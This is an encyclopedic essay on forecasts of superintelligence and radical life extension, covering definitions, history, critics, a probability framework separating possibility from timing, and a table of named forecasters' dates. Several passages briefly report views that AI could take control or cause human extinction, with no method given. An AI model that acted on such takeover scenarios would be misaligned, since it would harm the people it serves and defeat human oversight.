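# Forecasts of superintelligence and radical life extension by futurists and their critics

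## What is being forecast, and who the advocates and critics are

Superintelligence and radical life extension are the main predictions of a loose group of futurists, of whom the American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best known. They expect machines to greatly outdo the best human minds, and medicine or machinery to let people live far longer than anyone has so far. Many expect at least one of these advances this century. Their critics include computer scientists, philosophers, biologists and demographers. Some think the advances will come later than forecast, others think they are impossible, and at least one prominent critic thinks life extension might well work but wants people to resist it.

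Both camps use the key words loosely, so the definitions have to come first.

### The machine forecast

Human-level AI means AI that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do, but this definition is hard to apply. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion guide, raises the question of whether the machine must match people at everything an employer would pay for or only at mental tasks, and whether daydreaming counts as one. It is also unclear which people the machine must match, how many of them, and whether it would qualify if it pushed almost everyone out of work by being cheaper while doing a worse job. If the test is the number of jobs taken over, farm machinery reached human level long ago, because almost everyone used to work in farming. Two forecasters who give different dates for human-level AI may therefore have different machines in mind.

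The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Neither does a large company or the scientific community. These can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects. Bostrom gave the example that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Under his definition, a superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious.

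In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind like ours running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would reach even one human insight.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and so produces superintelligence quickly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than the whole of humanity, which is well beyond what Bostrom's definition requires. Because the term describes how superintelligence would arrive and how fast, someone can expect superintelligence to come slowly, over many decades of ordinary engineering, without believing in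 an intelligence explosion.

"Singularity" has the least consistent meaning of these terms. It refers to a predicted break in history caused by technology, but authors differ on the nature of the break, so each use needs to be attributed to an author. Vinge defines it by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, while Kurzweil means a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats it as a later name for the intelligence explosion.

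Mind uploading would put an existing human mind into a machine. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a particular brain in detail and then building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. The model must also reproduce the internal causes of that behaviour. Engineers would need a complete list of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but they would not need to understand how it produces thought. The workshop behind the report deliberately did not address whether the running program would be the same person.

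### The longevity forecast

Life expectancy is the average length of life, while maximum lifespan is the longest anyone has lived, and either can change without the other. If a country stops losing infants to infection, its life expectancy rises a great deal, even if nobody reaches a greater age than before. Jeanne Calment holds the record of 122 years, which has stood since 1997. People have long guessed at an upper limit. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* cites Psalm 90, which puts the limit at 80, and the Romans, whose official figure was 100 or 110.

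There are two kinds of life expectancy, and confusing them causes trouble. Period life expectancy takes the death rates of a single year and assumes they never change. Our World in Data's *Period versus cohort measures* (2023) illustrates the method with 1,000 imaginary infants. If infants died that year at a rate of 5 per 1,000, then 995 reach their first birthday. The survivors next face that same year's death rate for one-year-olds, then its rate for two-year-olds, and so on until none remain. The average age at death of all 1,000 is the period life expectancy. Real people don't live under a single year's death rates, since a baby born this year will turn seventy with the medicine available seventy years from now.

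Cohort life expectancy follows real people born in the same year. Most readers assume this is the number they are getting, but nobody can know it until the whole cohort has died, so for the living it depends on projections. The British statistics office, the ONS, says these projections will be wrong to some extent. For people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, it puts cohort life expectancy about 8 to 10 years above the period figure, because death rates kept falling, or should keep falling, as those people age.

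Radical life extension means lengthening human lives far beyond past experience, and authors differ widely about how far. The British researcher de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, treats a 30% gain in lifespan as modest and writes seriously about the first person to reach 1,000. The most extreme version is "medical immortality", a phrase that *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes from a popular book. A medically immortal person would be immune to infection and decay but could still die in an accident.

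Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. A person's expected remaining years normally shrink with age, but past this point they would hold steady or grow. De Grey compares this to walking off a cliff with a jet pack. Weak thrust only delays the landing, but strong enough thrust carries the person upward. The first treatments need only keep patients healthy long enough to receive better ones, which must in turn keep them healthy until the next arrive. A critic can therefore object that the first treatments might not come, or that later ones might not follow quickly enough.

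### A short history

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, for instance because it goes to infinity. Later writers have relied heavily on Ulam's sentence, though it gives no date and doesn't mention thinking machines, and Vinge observed that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind. Ulam also recalled that von Neumann was mostly right about the course of the Second World War but wrong in thinking another calamity extremely likely soon after it.

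*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the forecast of superintelligent machines to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and eventually to take control. The British mathematician I. J. Good had the idea of runaway machine intelligence by 1959 and gave it its lasting form in 1965. He held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at the time, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and so can design machines better than itself. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.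 Good also thought it would probably run on vast artificial neural circuitry, which now looks like a good guess.

Vinge connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. He used it in a magazine piece in 1983, and ten years later he gave a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium that spread widely online. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear. Computers might become superhuman by themselves, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely coupled to computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or they might use biology to improve the human brain directly. On how bad the era after the singularity could be, he answered "pretty bad", and he named the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility, though perhaps not the most frightening.

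Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience and gave it an optimistic form. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, its 2005 successor *The Singularity Is Near* and the 2024 sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer* base their forecasts on long records of exponential growth in computing, and he complains that his critics assume progress is linear. In the 2005 book he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in 2024. He expects people to merge with the machines and so keep up with them.

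In the early 2000s, most researchers who hoped to lengthen life wanted to slow the accumulation of damage in the body, often with drugs that imitate the effects of eating less. De Grey proposed to repair the damage after it occurs. He sorted the damage into seven categories, matched each with a foreseeable therapy, and named the programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. Other biologists found it hardest to accept his claim that the programme could be extended indefinitely without any further conceptual breakthrough.

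### Why the two forecasts travel together

Forecasts of superintelligence and radical life extension are linked partly because a superintelligence could do research on ageing. If ageing is a hard but soluble scientific problem, a mind better than the best scientists should solve it sooner. Vinge expected greater intelligence to bring within a century developments that people had thought were a million years away, and a cure for ageing is an obvious candidate. But the link is weaker than it looks, because even a brilliant hypothesis about human lifespan needs testing in humans, who age slowly.

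Uploading is the other link between superintelligence and life extension, since a person who runs on a computer no longer has a body that ages. Sandberg and Bostrom list back-up copies and "digital immortality" among the reasons to care about brain emulation, provided that it is affordable and the worries about identity can be answered. *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation*, from the life-extension site Fight Aging!, imagines a brain spread over a thousand separate sites so that no single landslide or meteorite could destroy it, and likens the purpose of the Oxford roadmap to that of SENS. In 2011 *Time* magazine merged the two predictions in the title of an article on Kurzweil's singularity, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

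Superintelligence and radical life extension are separate forecasts. De Grey made his 2004 case for life extension without using AI, so it could succeed even if computers never become much more intelligent. Yudkowsky and colleagues treat an intelligence explosion as a possible catastrophe, which would not lengthen anyone's life. Evidence for one forecast therefore supports the other only if one of the links between them holds.

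### The critics

Several of the best-known doubters of superintelligence come from computing. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, point out that technologies tend to follow an S-curve, in which improvement accelerates and then levels off. Jeff Hawkins, who designed early handheld computers and later turned to brain theory, thinks a self-improving machine would run into the limits of computing power and reach the same point we would have reached anyway, only a bit sooner. Gordon Moore, whose law about the growth of chips is often cited by advocates, did not expect a singularity either. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the forecast of superintelligence but disputes that it will end well. He first wanted to hurry it along, but within months he began to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence with it.

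Other critics raise philosophical doubts about whether machines can have minds at all. Vinge himself described the arguments of the philosopher John Searle and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose as respected, and he conceded that if either is right, the singularity might never come. Searle argues that running a program doesn't amount to understanding anything. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether a machine has inner experience, so a machine could meet that definition even if Searle is right.

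Among the critics, the bioethicist Leon Kass fears that radical life extension will succeed. In a 2004 radio debate, the biologist David Sinclair told him this was a false alarm, because medicine could add perhaps 30% to human lifespan and no more. Kass replied that science rarely stops at a modest success. De Grey, who disagrees with Kass about almost everything else, thought Kass had won the point.

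Sinclair was expressing a view common among biologists of ageing at the time, that gains would be real but limited. Some critics now object to discussing radical extension at all. *Ethics of a long life*, a German article from 2024, argues that talk of thousand-year lives distracts from practical problems and that the biology of ageing does not aim at radical extension. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), whose authors include a specialist in cancer cell biology, finds none of the prominent proposals for open-ended life feasible, partly because the body is so interconnected that interfering with ageing is likely to do harm elsewhere.

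Demographers argue from records of deaths, and they disagree about whether human lifespan has a limit. The biologist Blagosklonny (2021) writes in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that leading demographers believe in a natural limit near 122 years. He rejects this, arguing that drugs and diets have extended maximum lifespan in laboratory animals and that nobody has yet properly tried the same in people. Other researchers interpret recent falls in old-age mortality as a sign that no limit is in view.

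Historians and sociologists tend to ask where the belief comes from. The science journalist John Horgan made this kind of criticism bluntly in 2008, when he called the singularity a religious vision and borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke about "the rapture for nerds". Kurzweil answers that he relies on data about computing. Horgan may well be right about why the idea appeals to people who are afraid of dying, but a comforting forecast can still be correct, and knowing why people believe it is little help in judging the predicted date.

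### Late 2026

Some of the people who build AI systems now talk as if the singularity had begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity". He described a continuing exponential curve with no single tipping point, which is a looser idea than Good's machine, and he has a commercial interest in the claim. Gains in human lifespan have been less dramatic. American life expectancy reached a record 79 years in 2024, according to KIOS's *U.S. life expectancy hits a new high* (2026), mainly because fewer people died of drug overdoses and COVID-19. McPhillips (2026), in *US life expectancy on track to reach record high*, reports the lowest American death rate on record for 2025, so life expectancy probably set another record that year. In Japan, News On Japan's *Japan Life Expectancy Rises for Both Men and Women* gives 87.33 years for women and 81.35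 for men in 2025, up about a fifth of a year for women and a quarter of a year for men.

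## How to tell a dispute about dates from a dispute about possibility

It is often hard to tell whether a critic of superintelligence or radical life extension is disputing the date or the possibility, because a forecast such as "10% by 2050" is consistent with both. Asking for two probabilities, one that the technology is possible at all and one that it arrives by 2050 if it is possible, would help distinguish them.

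### One forecast, two numbers

The probability of an event by a given year is a product:

P(event by year t) = p × G(t)

The probability that the event happens by year t is p × G(t), where p is plausibility, the probability that the event ever happens, and G(t) is conditional timing, the probability that it happens by year t if it happens at all. G(t) rises towards 1 as t increases, so the forecast rises towards p and never exceeds it. If "ever" is too vague, p can be the probability that the event happens before a distant date, such as the year 3000. G(t) is then the probability that it happens by year t if it happens before 3000.

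Medical statisticians call this structure the mixture cure model. J. W. Boag used it in 1949 to estimate the proportion of cancer patients cured by treatment. The model assumes that some patients will never relapse and that the rest eventually will. A patient who is well after two years could belong to either group. Doctors can still estimate the cured share because they follow many patients for years, until the relapses stop and the curve goes flat. Forecasters of superintelligence have only one history to observe and are still in the early part of it, so they have to argue for a value of p instead of estimating it from a flat curve.

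Two hypothetical sceptics, Ann and Ben, both put the probability of superintelligence by 2050 at 10%, but for different reasons. Ann thinks it will probably never exist (p = 0.20), but gives it an even chance of arriving by 2050 if it is coming at all (G = 0.50). Ben is nearly sure that it is coming (p = 0.95), but expects it to take a long time (G = 0.105). Their forecasts for 2200 differ widely, because Ann can't go above 20% for any date. Ben's forecast depends on the shape of his curve, but if he assumes the same yearly chance from 2026 onwards, he gets about 52% by 2200.

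Ann and Ben would also react differently if 2050 passed without a superintelligence. By Bayes' theorem, p would then become p(1 − G)/(1 − pG). 1,000 imaginary histories make this easier to follow. On Ann's view, 800 of them never contain a superintelligence and 200 do, 100 of them by 2050. Reaching 2050 without one rules out those 100. Of the 900 histories that remain, 100 still have a superintelligence ahead, so Ann's p falls from 20% to about 11%. On Ben's view, 950 histories contain a superintelligence, and about 100 are again ruled out. About 850 of the remaining 900 still have one ahead, so his p only falls from 95% to about 94%.

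Carol, an enthusiast, shares Ben's p of 0.95 but puts G(2050) at 0.90. If 2050 passes without superintelligence, she rules out 855 of her 1,000 histories. Superintelligence arrives later in 95 of the remaining 145, so her p drops to about 66%. The missed date would give a critic a good argument against Carol but almost none against Ben, because it counts against possibility mainly for people who expected an early arrival.

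The calculation assumes that Carol was right about G. After the miss, she may decide instead that her curve was too steep and leave p unchanged. That is reasonable up to a point, since nobody knows the true curve and a miss is evidence about that too. But if she changes the curve after every miss and never changes p, no missed date can count against her belief that the event is coming.

### Disputes about the event itself

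Both numbers refer to an event, and people often have different events in mind. In *When will the technological singularity occur?*, the physicist Baird (2013) answers that it never will. He defines the singularity as the point where technological advances become "essentially infinite", and on that definition he is surely right. If computing power doubles every two years, it is still finite on every date. To reach infinity by a particular date, the doublings would have to speed up. If the first took ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, infinitely many would fit into twenty years. But Vinge requires only greater-than-human intelligence, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 could therefore accept Baird's answer without changing the date.

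It helps to break the event into steps. Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, did this for Vinge's version. Step A is computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. In step B these computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence, and in step C the world changes beyond recognition. Each step needs the one before it, so the probability of the whole is

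p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where p(B|A) means the probability of B given that A happens. Nielsen thought a reasonable person could choose anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for A and for B given A, and from 0.2 to 0.9 for C given B. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2%, and multiplying the highest gives just over 70%. For people of moderate views he narrowed the range to roughly 1 to 50%.

Laying out the steps can show two people that they agree about one step and disagree about another. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) treats the possibility of creating human equivalence in a machine as an open controversy, but claims that if it can be done, more intelligent machines will almost certainly follow shortly. Someone could reject the claim that human equivalence is possible and still accept the claim about what would follow, or the reverse.

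Nielsen's first step has a deadline built into it, however, so his p(A) already mixes plausibility with timing. This matters for his argument. He says he would struggle to take seriously anyone who put p(A) at 0.01, because such confidence would require a deep insight into how human thought works, and nobody has one. That is a fair reply to a person who says machines can't think. It is less obviously a reply to a person who thinks human-level AI is possible and will take five hundred years. That person doesn't need a theory of thought, only a view about how slowly hard sciences move. (Whether anyone can have a well-founded view of that sort is another matter, and it comes up again below.)

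People can also agree about the event and its date while disagreeing about the outcome. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expect superintelligence, but Kurzweil thinks people will merge with it, while Yudkowsky fears a catastrophe. This disagreement doesn't directly change p or G, but expectations about the outcome can affect both. A government that expects extinction may try to stop the research, and a successful ban would make the event later or less likely. The same applies to life extension, which Kass wants people to resist.

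### Ten answers from 2008

IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report in the engineering magazine's June issue, included short answers from ten scientists, engineers and investors on whether they believed a singularity was coming. The magazine's editor, Glenn Zorpette, introduced the idea in its strong form, in which the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence would start a cycle of machines building smarter machines, with each generation taking weeks or days. The respondents didn't all use that definition. The Science Fiction Biology blog's *The Singularity* (2008) reported that only three of the ten, Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman, expected the singularity within 70 years.

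| Respondent | Will it happen? | When? | What event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | It might someday | Probably not in the next couple of centuries | Humans stop being the highest sentient beings |
| John Casti, modeller of complex systems | Yes, the idea is sound | Within 70 years | A new dominant species appears and goes its own way |
| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm and Numenta | Smarter machines yes, runaway growth never | Smarter machines perhaps quickly | Machines designing machines, with exponential gains |
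| Steven Pinker, psychologist | No reason to believe it | No date | Not defined |
| Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel | Unlikely | Not for a long time | Machines that match the whole human being, hands included |
| T. J. Rodgers, chip company founder | No | No date | Not defined |
| Gordon Bell, computer designer | Basically yes | No date, and he can't see the steps | Computers know everything people know and solve problems better |
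| Eric Hahn, software entrepreneur | Yes | Within 70 years | Machine intelligence |
| Jim Fruchterman, social entrepreneur | Plausible | Within 70 years | A major shift in the rate of technological change |
| Esther Dyson, technology investor | Not the machine version | No date | A singularity that comes from biology |

Hofstadter and Casti disagree about dates. Hofstadter expected a long wait because he thought life and intelligence were far more complex than the believers supposed, but he never said that the complexity was beyond any machine. Casti said the only real issue for him was the time frame. If both had given numbers, their values of p might have been fairly close, with curves centuries apart.

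Hofstadter's later change of mind fits this reading. In a 2023 interview, quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that AI systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but might well surpass them very soon. His estimate had gone from centuries to a few years, an enormous change in G that required little or no change in p. He could imagine a handover to machines being all right if it took hundreds of years, but the speed of the actual change terrified him.

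Hawkins disagrees with the believers about what will happen. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, possibly soon, and he expected some of them to be creative and self-aware. But he ruled out runaway growth, because exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time exponentially, and he saw no reason why intelligent machines should escape that limit. He also argued that intelligence depends largely on training and experience, so a better-designed machine would still need time to become an expert. In Nielsen's terms, Hawkins gives A a high probability and B a probability of about zero. Listing him simply as a sceptic, or as someone who says "never", would be misleading, because he seems to expect superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

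Pinker's answer is harder to classify. He said that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, and he listed domed cities, jet-pack commuting, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars as futures from his childhood that never came. He challenges the evidence for p without establishing that p is low. Nothing in physics seems to forbid a domed city, and people probably could have built one but had better uses for the money. So p has to account for both the chance that an event is impossible and the chance that it is possible but never happens.

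Moore didn't think the singularity was likely, at least for a long time, and admitted, "I don't know why I feel that way". His doubt that it would happen suggests a low p, while the qualification about time suggests a late G. His one stated reason was that evolution gave humans more than intellect, such as hands that can manipulate things, and he couldn't see machines closing the whole gap. He thought this problem would remain even if machines became intellectually more capable than people, so his objection doesn't apply if superintelligence is defined only by intellectual work.

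Rodgers compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life, saying that if it were there, we would have seen it by now. This argument from a missed date works only if the thing would probably have appeared by now, assuming it is possible. Aliens have had billions of years to show up, so the lack of any sign of them may be evidence against their existence. But hardly anyone in 2008 claimed that superintelligence should already have arrived. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, and even a firm believer would have put the probability of superintelligence arriving by 2008 close to zero.

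Zorpette's own attack, on radical life extension, mixes the two kinds of objection. The blog quotes him dismissing Kurzweil's conclusion that some people alive today will live indefinitely. That conclusion has a deadline, the lifetime of people now living, so a critic can reject it and still think that people born in 2200 will live for a thousand years. Zorpette complained that the believers predict their breakthroughs within a period "so conveniently short" that they can hope to benefit, which is a reasonable suspicion about G. He also accused them of a poor grasp of neuroscience and human physiology, which could bear on p, G or both, depending on what they had got wrong.

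Two other specialists featured in the issue were more clearly disputing dates. The physicist Richard Jones thought the believers were underestimating the leap from current nanotechnology to robots that repair the body from inside, which he compared to the leap from a horse and buggy to a spacecraft. Gerry Rubin, who directed a laboratory that was mapping the fruit fly's brain, called the fly a 20-year problem and said that solving it would be one-fifth of the way to understanding the human mind. At a steady pace, the whole task would take a century.

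### Aaronson and Yudkowsky

A few months later the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) made the case for "possible but not soon" in *The Singularity Is Far*. He had just read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and liked much of it. He agreed that ending death would be good and that nothing is wrong with overcoming nature through technology. He also accepted that the singularity was compatible with all known laws of physics and might happen if humans survived long enough. But he didn't believe it was near, even though he counted anything before 2300 as near. If forced to guess, he said, he expected human-level AI to be "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

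Aaronson gave five reasons for not spending his life on the subject, and they don't all support the same conclusion. His most important one came from his own field. Theorists there can often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to look for an easier question that someone has to answer first. Human-level AI depends on many such questions, which suggests that the wait will be long and that nobody can say how long. Aaronson admitted that the greatest mathematicians couldn't judge how far they were from solving the problems they worked on.

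His second reason concerned p. The further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. Perhaps something in neuroscience or physics will make uploading look silly, and it is little reassurance that nobody can yet say what, since the project might take centuries. His third reason, that other people were already working on the question, bears on how to spend a career but not on the forecast. The fourth was the Doomsday Argument, a probabilistic argument that humanity may be closer to its end than its beginning. That lowers p, because a civilisation that destroys itself cannot go on to build superintelligence. His fifth was his experience of AI research, where he had seen exciting progress and a very long way still to go. He rejected the idea that a field must either be failing or be on track to reach its final goal within our lifetimes, which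 he thought the history of science did not support.

So even a critic who sets out to dispute the date ends up with some doubts about the event. Aaronson also disagreed about definitions. He didn't accept that future machines would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. In the theory of computation, all machines above a certain threshold can simulate one another, and they differ only in speed. A mind ten thousand times faster than ours would be impressive, but people could in principle follow what it did in very slow motion. In Vinge's terms, Aaronson accepted weak superhumanity but doubted the strong kind.

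Yudkowsky replied in the comments that there might be as much time as Aaronson thought, but he objected to Aaronson's confidence. He argued that when progress depends on fundamental breakthroughs, nobody can predict its timing well, even with Moore's law. A problem always feels hard to people who don't know how to solve it, and they mistake this feeling for evidence that the solution is far off. He accused Aaronson of "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". Astronomers can be sure there is no clever shortcut to making a star from hydrogen because they understand what it takes, he argued, but nobody understood intelligence that well. He added that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a hundred years off, and still did when they were five years off.

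Aaronson answered that he was offering a probabilistic guess and claimed no special knowledge. He disputed the example of atomic energy. He said physicists in the 1930s quickly understood that a bomb was feasible and that it would take the industrial effort of a whole country, but they did not foresee that the United States would enter the war and make that effort. He thought the real disagreement was over the word "key". To him, AI resembled cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys", each opening a door with more locks behind it.

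Yudkowsky's argument is good, but it gives no reason to expect an early date. Ignorance about the route justifies a wide G, with some probability on the next ten years and some on the next several centuries. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had offered a similar spread in the IEEE Spectrum issue. He named four abilities that a general AI would need, including the object recognition of a two-year-old and the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, and said that getting all four might take 10 years or 100. Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia put very little probability on early dates. A commenter named Michael Vassar objected that he could think of only a few human goals that took centuries of steady progress and essentially none that took millennia. Aaronson then widened his G considerably by restoring a phrase he had cut from his first draft, about the "obvious potential for black swans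 along the way".

The example of atomic energy may also support Yudkowsky's position more than Aaronson allowed. Physicists could judge how far away a bomb was because they had a theory of what it required, and AI had no comparable theory in 2008. Since then, neural networks trained on large amounts of data have made progress on many problems that researchers once treated separately, including vision, translation and conversation. This looks more like a few large keys than a million little ones. However, Yudkowsky was wrong to dismiss the growth in computing power, which turned out to matter a great deal.

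In 2008, Aaronson asked his commenters how anyone could prepare for an event many centuries away, or know that the preparations wouldn't do more harm than good. In 2022, he took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Taking the job doesn't prove that he had changed his forecast, but it would make little sense if he still thought the event was that far away. He could have shortened his timeline drastically without retracting anything he had said about whether the event was possible.

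### Where the method gives out

The method works badly for very distant dates, because "never" and "in a thousand years" lead to almost the same predictions for any period that people now alive will see. No practical amount of waiting will settle such a dispute. Suppose one person says human-level AI will never come. Another is certain that it will, with the same chance every year and even odds that it takes more than a thousand years. The second person gives it only about a 7% chance in the next century. Someone who started at 50% on each view and saw a century pass without human-level AI would move only to about 52% in favour of "never".

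Many published statements also give neither number. Markoff (2016), in *When Is the Singularity?*, wrote in the *New York Times* that, according to most researchers, machines won't make people obsolete "for a long time, if ever". "For a long time" is about G and "if ever" is about p, and a researcher could agree with the sentence while holding almost any view except that the event is close. The headline was a little more precise. It said the singularity would probably not come in the reader's lifetime, which puts p × G below one half for a date that depends on the reader's age.

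Sometimes the wording of a question makes it hard to tell whether experts disagree about dates or about possibility. In 2017 IEEE Spectrum asked experts when computers would be as capable as the brain, and published the answers in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*. The question assumes that such computers will eventually exist (p = 1). The answers ran from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years", as Crowder (2017) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and anyone who thought it would probably never happen had no natural way to say so. The economist Robin Hanson gave two dates, about a century if people manage to emulate brains and two to four centuries if they don't. These are more informative than a single date, but nobody can combine them into one curve without knowing how likely he thinks emulation is. Some later surveys ask about possibility and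 timing separately. Older predictions rarely allow that separation, and to compare a large number of them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had to assign each one a single date.

When a critic gives no numbers, readers can often tell which kind of dispute it is by asking whether the objection would delay the event or prevent it. The neurobiologist Steven Rose, whom the 2008 IEEE Spectrum issue quoted, made one objection of each kind. He suspected that the brain also computes at scales above and below the neuron, so its total power might be many orders of magnitude greater than the believers assumed. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold underestimate adds only about twenty years to the forecast, though the delay would be far longer if the doubling stopped. Rose also denied that a person consists of algorithms that could move from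 a body to a different material. If he is right about that, uploading will never work, but a superintelligence that isn't a copy of a person would still be possible as far as this objection goes.

In his argument for an intelligence explosion, David Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so a critic can't answer him just by saying that AI will take longer than enthusiasts expect.

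Claims of impossibility need the same inspection, because some of them depend on the present state of knowledge. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the one that produces human thought. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, and haven't ruled out other kinds of theory. If Rapaport is right, they have ruled out artificial general intelligence only until someone finds better mathematics, which might take ten years or a thousand.

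## What named forecasters have predicted, for when, and with what outcome

Public forecasts of superintelligence and radical life extension usually give a year but no probability. Readers have to infer from the wording what event the forecaster means and how confident he or she is. The table below has one statement from each of the best-known forecasters and critics, most of whom have also given other dates.

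| Forecaster | Stated in | Event | Date | Probability | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, novelist and mathematician | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence by any route | 2005 to 2030 | None, but a date outside the range would surprise him | The human era ends |
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | 1998 | Cheap computers powerful enough for humanlike robots | 2020s | None | Robots evolve into new artificial species |
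| Robin Hanson, economist | 2017 | Computers as capable as the brain | About a century with brain emulation, two to four centuries without | None | Very fast growth, with people retired and rich |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2017 | Human-level AI | A small number of decades | None, but great uncertainty both ways | A new era, with control of the machines as the main worry |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | 2017 | Machines that read and reason about new situations as fluently as people | 2037 to 2067 | None | Possibly unprecedented progress in science and medicine |
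| Ben Goertzel, AI researcher | 2018 | Human-level AI | Before 2028 | None | Not stated |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | 2018 | Humanlike intelligence in machines | 2200 | None | Slow change, with people and robots merging |
| Aubrey de Grey, longevity researcher | 2021 | Longevity escape velocity | 2036 | 50% | People who keep up with treatment avoid the ill health of old age |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 2023 | AI more intelligent than people | 2028 to 2043 | None, and little confidence | A 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years (stated in 2024) |
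| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | "Probably" | Probably good, with a 10 to 20% chance of disaster |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 2024 | Superintelligence | A few thousand days | "Possible" | Great prosperity |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields | As early as 2026, possibly much later | None | Decades of medical progress in a few years, if people manage the risks |
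| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | 2024 | Machines that reason and plan as people do | Years, if not a decade | None | Machines with no drive to dominate |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | 2025 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of people | 2030 | About 50% | Abundance and cures for most diseases |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 2025 | Human-level AI, then escape velocity, then the singularity as he defines it | 2029, about 2032 and 2045 | None | People merge with machines |
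| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2025 | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods | None | Near certainty about the outcome | Everyone dies |

Only de Grey and Hassabis attach a number to a date. Hinton and Musk put their numbers on the outcome instead.

The forecasts describe such different events that averaging their dates would be meaningless. Moravec's forecast concerns hardware, which could arrive decades before anyone knows how to program it. Marcus's machine has to read and reason well but doesn't need to handle objects. A drug that made people far more intelligent would fulfil Vinge's forecast without any progress in AI.

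### Kurzweil's dates for machines

Kurzweil gave a range of dates for human-level AI in his first book on the subject and in 1999 settled on 2029, as he recalled in an interview with Worth. He has not changed that date since.

He has been less consistent about what will happen in 2029. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode in 2022, he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test in 2029. Judges in the test exchange typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if they can't reliably tell which is which. Two years later, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said his 1999 forecast had covered both the Turing test and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer that can do basically anything a human can. By January 2026, he required AGI to be an expert in thousands of fields and combine insights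 from all of them. According to a Lifeboat Foundation summary, he now considers the Turing test an inadequate measure.

Kurzweil has replaced the Turing test with a harder one, in which a machine must outdo experts in thousands of subjects. A machine can hold a convincing conversation long before it can do that. Another speaker in the January 2026 discussion thought machines had already passed the Turing test, "with a whimper". If Kurzweil had kept to that test, he could have claimed that machines had met his forecast several years before 2029.

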